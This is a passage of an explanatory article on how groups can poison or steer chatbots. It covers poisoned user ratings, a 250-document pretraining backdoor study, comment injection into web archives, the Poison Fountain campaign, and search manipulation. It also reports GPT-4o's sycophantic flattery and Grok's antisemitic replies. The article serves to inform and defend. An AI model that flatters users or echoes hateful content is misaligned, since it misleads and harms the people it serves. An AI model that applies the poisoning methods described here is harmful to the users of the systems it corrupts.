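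They combined 200 poisoned ratings with 1,800 ordinary ones and used them to train Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Then they asked it ordinary questions about the planted content. The table shows how often it gave the attackers' answer.

| Planted content | Multiple-choice questions | Open questions |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about an invented animal | 65% (5% before) | No clear effect |
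| False financial news | 81% (34% before) | No clear effect |
| Insecure computer code | 53% | 60% |

The open questions matter more, because people rarely offer a chatbot two answers to choose from. On these, the poisoned ratings failed to plant false facts but did make the model write insecure code. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to make it contradict what it has learned. When they increased the poisoned ratings to 5,000 out of 10,000, the false facts appeared in 16 per cent of open answers, but a large company is unlikely to train on data that is half poisoned. They did not test hateful language. It may be more like the insecure code, since training data contains plenty of it, but companies also train models specifically to avoid it.

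The number of poisoned ratings mattered more than their share. With 100 of them among 10,000 ordinary ratings, the model still chose the false financial news 73 per cent of the time on multiple-choice questions. The researchers think this is because ordinary ratings concern other subjects and so don't counteract the poisoned ones. By contrast, honest reCAPTCHA users were shown the same words as the 4chan users and outvoted them.

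The results are weaker than the paper's title implies. With a second common training method, the multiple-choice figure was only 11 per cent, although the researchers call the effects comparable. They also tested GPT-5, a much stronger model, which produced the planted answer 43 per cent of the time when told to choose at random. But they could not train GPT-5, so this tests only the first half of the attack.

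If a company trained on raw ratings, one patient person could supply 200, or 20 forum members could supply ten each. They would have to wait for the next update to find out whether the attack had worked, and the company could screen the ratings in the meantime, for example with trust scores for users. The planted behaviour would last at least until the company retrained or replaced the model. Ordinary tests might not reveal it, because the poisoned models did about as well as before on a general knowledge test.

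### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, users' ratings appear to have helped make GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic without any attack. After an update that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April, the model flattered people, agreed with their doubts, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training signals. People sometimes approve of an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI believed that the ratings and several other changes had weakened its main training signal, which had kept flattery in check. It called this an early assessment and did not say how much the ratings had contributed. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

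Users preferred flattery without anyone organising them, and if enough people share a taste, their ratings can push a model towards it. /pol/ users could not count on others sharing their taste, since most ChatGPT users would presumably give a hateful answer a thumbs down.

Before OpenAI released the update, its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went with the users' opinion. It measured that opinion partly through thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so users' preference for agreement could have distorted both the training and the test meant to catch its effects. An organised group could exploit the same overlap to make a bad update look popular, but only if enough of its members happened to be in the test.

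By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It also promised to test for sycophancy, try some updates on volunteers first, and block a release over bad behaviour even when the ratings looked good. These measures could also catch some organised manipulation, although the account includes no mention of screening ratings for manipulation.

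### A fixed number of documents

Before a chatbot learns from ratings, its developer trains it on an enormous amount of text, much of it from public websites, in a stage called pretraining. Until recently, researchers usually assumed that an attacker had to control some percentage of this text to poison the model, which a small group would be unable to do for large models.

Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). The researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They trained 72 models from scratch, each with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text.

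The poisoned documents were designed to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when someone uses a particular trigger phrase. The model was supposed to produce gibberish after the phrase and write normally otherwise. The researchers measured success by comparing the perplexity (unpredictability) of its output with and without the phrase. An increase of 50 already meant a clear decline in quality. With 250 documents, the increase was over 200 for every size of model, but the attack failed with 100.

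The larger models had read over 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest, but this did not protect them. The table compares the 250 documents with the number an attacker would need to control 0.1 per cent of the text, a share used in earlier experiments. The comparison uses the study's average document length of 1,680 tokens, which are the words and pieces of words that a model reads.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Documents for a 0.1% share | Documents that worked |
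|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 7,100 | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 23,800 | 250 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 83,300 | 250 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 154,800 | 250 |

For the largest model, 50 forum members would each have to get about 3,100 documents into the training data to reach a 0.1 per cent share, but only five each to reach a total of 250. As developers collect more text, the task gets harder if attackers need a fixed share of the data, but easier if they need a fixed number of documents, because a larger collection offers more places to put them.

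Souly and colleagues point out that larger models need fewer examples to learn, which may make up for the extra ordinary text they train on. It probably also helps that ordinary documents almost never contain the trigger phrase, so nothing in them contradicts the poisoned examples.

They found the same pattern when they taught an existing model to switch from English to German, and when they poisoned a later stage of training so that a model would comply with harmful requests. In that later stage, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. But *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) notes that attacks on later stages generally assume access that ordinary web users don't have. Ratings are the main exception, because ordinary users can submit them.

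The result is a limited guide to current models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) stresses that the largest model in the study was much smaller than the leading ones, and that producing gibberish is far simpler than, for example, stealing data. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found that sensitivity to poison depended on a model's size and how far its training had progressed, so the number may not be constant for every kind of poison. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean text gradually weakened the German backdoor. They did not test whether any of their pretraining backdoors would survive the training that turns a model into a chatbot.

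A backdoor would also be a poor way to repeat what happened with Tay. It affects only people who type the trigger, so strangers would never see it unless the trigger was a phrase they were likely to type, such as a celebrity's name. Ordinary documents would then contain the trigger too, so the attackers would lose the advantage of being the only ones using it.

### Getting comments into the training data

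Anthropic argued in its summary of the study that attackers' main difficulty was getting any of their text into the training data, since someone who could guarantee that one page was included could always make that page longer.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often comments on other people's websites would get through. They did not post anything on live sites. Instead they took pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use, replaced real comments with their own, and ran the pages through the filters for an open training dataset. They multiplied three probabilities:

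- 3.4 per cent of pages had comments
- 71.9 per cent of the planted comments survived when software extracted the text
- 5.5 per cent of those then passed the filters

The product is about 0.13 per cent, so an attacker trying pages at random would need to try roughly 190,000 to get 250 into the data. An attacker who tried only pages with comments would need about 6,300, which a few hundred people could manage by hand. Both figures assume that websites accept the comments and that the crawler returns to collect them.

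But these comments averaged 38 words, far shorter than the documents that Souly and colleagues used. Graf and colleagues also trained their own models on comments that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. The lowest dose they tried on their largest, 1.3-billion-parameter model was 0.001 per cent of the training text, or about 520,000 tokens. At around 50 tokens per comment, that is about 10,000 comments in the data and 260,000 on the web. A smaller dose might have worked, but at this level the attackers would need automated accounts or a forum with very dedicated users.

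The table shows how often this model favoured the attackers' company. A model with no preference would score 50 per cent.

| Poison's share of the text | After pretraining | After chat training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 51.3% |
| 0.001% | 63.7% | 53.6% |
| 0.01% | 71.2% | 54.6% |
| 0.1% | 71.5% | 54.0% |

Pretraining on the comments gave the model a clear preference, but training it to be a chatbot removed most of the effect. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40 per cent of it. If larger models continue to retain less, comments like these would have little effect on a large commercial chatbot.

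Filters offer less protection than the 5.5 per cent figure suggests. They judge whole pages, and they rejected pages with genuine comments almost as often as pages with poisoned ones. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. In the researchers' tests, rewriting removed the gibberish poison but kept about two thirds of the claims about companies. Graf and colleagues recommend filtering comments separately from the rest of a page, and comparing copies of a page made at different times to see what strangers have added. If poison still gets through, a developer may have to repeat the pretraining, which is much harder than restoring an earlier version of a chatbot.

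### Poison Fountain

The 250-document result soon inspired a public campaign called Poison Fountain, which asks website owners to direct the crawlers that collect web pages for AI companies to a feed of corrupted text and code. Briefly's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them* quotes a January 2026 article in The Register that traced the idea to the study.

In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined the campaign's output and its Reddit forum. The campaign depended heavily on one developer, who ran the feed and wrote 54 per cent of the forum's posts. Website owners had to change a setting only once, and the developer could then update the poison for all of them. This is a clearer division of labour than anyone has documented for Tay.

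The researchers checked 322 documents from the feed by hand and found errors in 68 per cent. About 94 per cent of the feed's code passed a widely used set of filters, compared with 95 per cent of real code, because the filters check whether code is well formed, not whether it is correct. Yet Common Crawl had stored only 14 documents from the feed in the first half of 2026. It may have stored more documents from participating websites, but these are hard to trace because the feed produces new text for every request.

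Even 250 documents would not reproduce the result that inspired the campaign, because Souly and colleagues' documents all taught the same response to the same phrase, whereas the feed produces a different mistake each time. The participants agree on a target but not on a message. A model might become slightly less accurate, but no one has shown that this has happened.

Participants can't easily check, either, because AI companies don't publish what their crawlers store. Zhang and colleagues found 11 threads in which posters claimed that the output of such tools gets past filters and 16 in which they expected the filters to remove it. Someone who planted a backdoor could test for it by typing the trigger into the next model, but no equivalent test exists for mistakes scattered across many subjects.

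A better-resourced campaign can get far more text into Common Crawl. DFRLab, which investigates disinformation, found in *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) that the archive held about 40,000 English-language pages from Pravda, a network of Russian propaganda sites, by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. DFRLab expects these pages to skew models' answers about Russian foreign policy. Because the pages repeat the same political themes, they are more likely than Poison Fountain's random errors to push a model in one direction.

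### Grok and the posts it read

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, came closest to repeating Tay's public failure. Its account on X replies to people who tag it, and on 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler.

xAI blamed an update on the night of 7 July that had added outdated instructions to the ones Grok received. Willison (2025) quotes the lines that xAI identified as the cause. One told Grok to "Understand the tone, context and language of the post" and reflect that in its reply. Another told it not to worry about offending "people who are politically correct". According to xAI, these lines led Grok to echo hateful views that users had already expressed in the same thread.

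One person could set the tone of a thread and, without any retraining, affect Grok's next public reply. This falls between dictated and learned output, because Grok wrote its own words but followed the tone of posts it had just read, possibly by someone other than the person it was answering. Participants could experiment as quickly as Tay's users had. xAI mentioned growing abuse of the account but, unlike Microsoft, did not allege a coordinated attack.

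Musk's explanation that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts", reported in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, is incomplete. Czopek (2025) notes in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that days earlier xAI had published instructions telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". KnowTechie reports that the historian Angus Johnston also found cases in which Grok introduced hateful content without provocation. xAI says it found the faulty lines in Grok's instructions through experiments, which is better evidence than Microsoft gave about Tay. But those experiments don't show that users' posts caused every hateful reply, and xAI itself chose the instructions.

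The update was live for about 16 hours, almost exactly as long as Tay had tweeted. xAI then disabled the account's replies, although KEYT reports that people could still talk to Grok privately. The company deleted the instructions, published its new system prompt, and said it had added pre-release checks and tested Grok on the threads that had caused trouble. xAI already had a procedure for testing changes, but it either failed to catch the restored instructions or did not cover them.

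### Pages that a chatbot finds by searching

Chatbots that search the web can also pick up false claims from pages that nobody has pointed them to. In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing an article on his own website that ranked him as the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI tools were repeating the claim to people who asked. SoylentNews reproduces his explanation that chatbots are easier to mislead when they search for details missing from their training.

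In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, Schneier took Germain's stunt as proof that anyone can poison training data by creating a website. This repeats a common mistake about Tay. The chatbots probably found the page through search, since Germain had deliberately targeted their searches and a day is very little time for several companies to retrain their models. Deleting the page would therefore remove the chatbots' source, whereas deleting a poisoned page after training would leave the model unchanged.

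One person was enough because nobody else had written about journalists eating hot dogs. Germain acknowledged that the trick was harder on some subjects. A group might do better on those subjects by spreading the same claim across many pages, so that a search finds several apparent sources. Its members may not need their own websites, since Antipov (2026), in *Как обмануть ChatGPT короткой фразой c Reddit?*, describes research in which short comments on sites such as Reddit misled AI search tools.

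Google told the BBC that its ranking systems kept search results 99 per cent free of spam. It later revised its spam policy to cover manipulation of AI answers, but said this clarified what it was already doing. In May, the BBC found that people were still fooling Google's tools with the same techniques, according to Dnes.bg's *Разкриха колко лесно се манипулира ИИ на Google, за да разпространява лъжи*.
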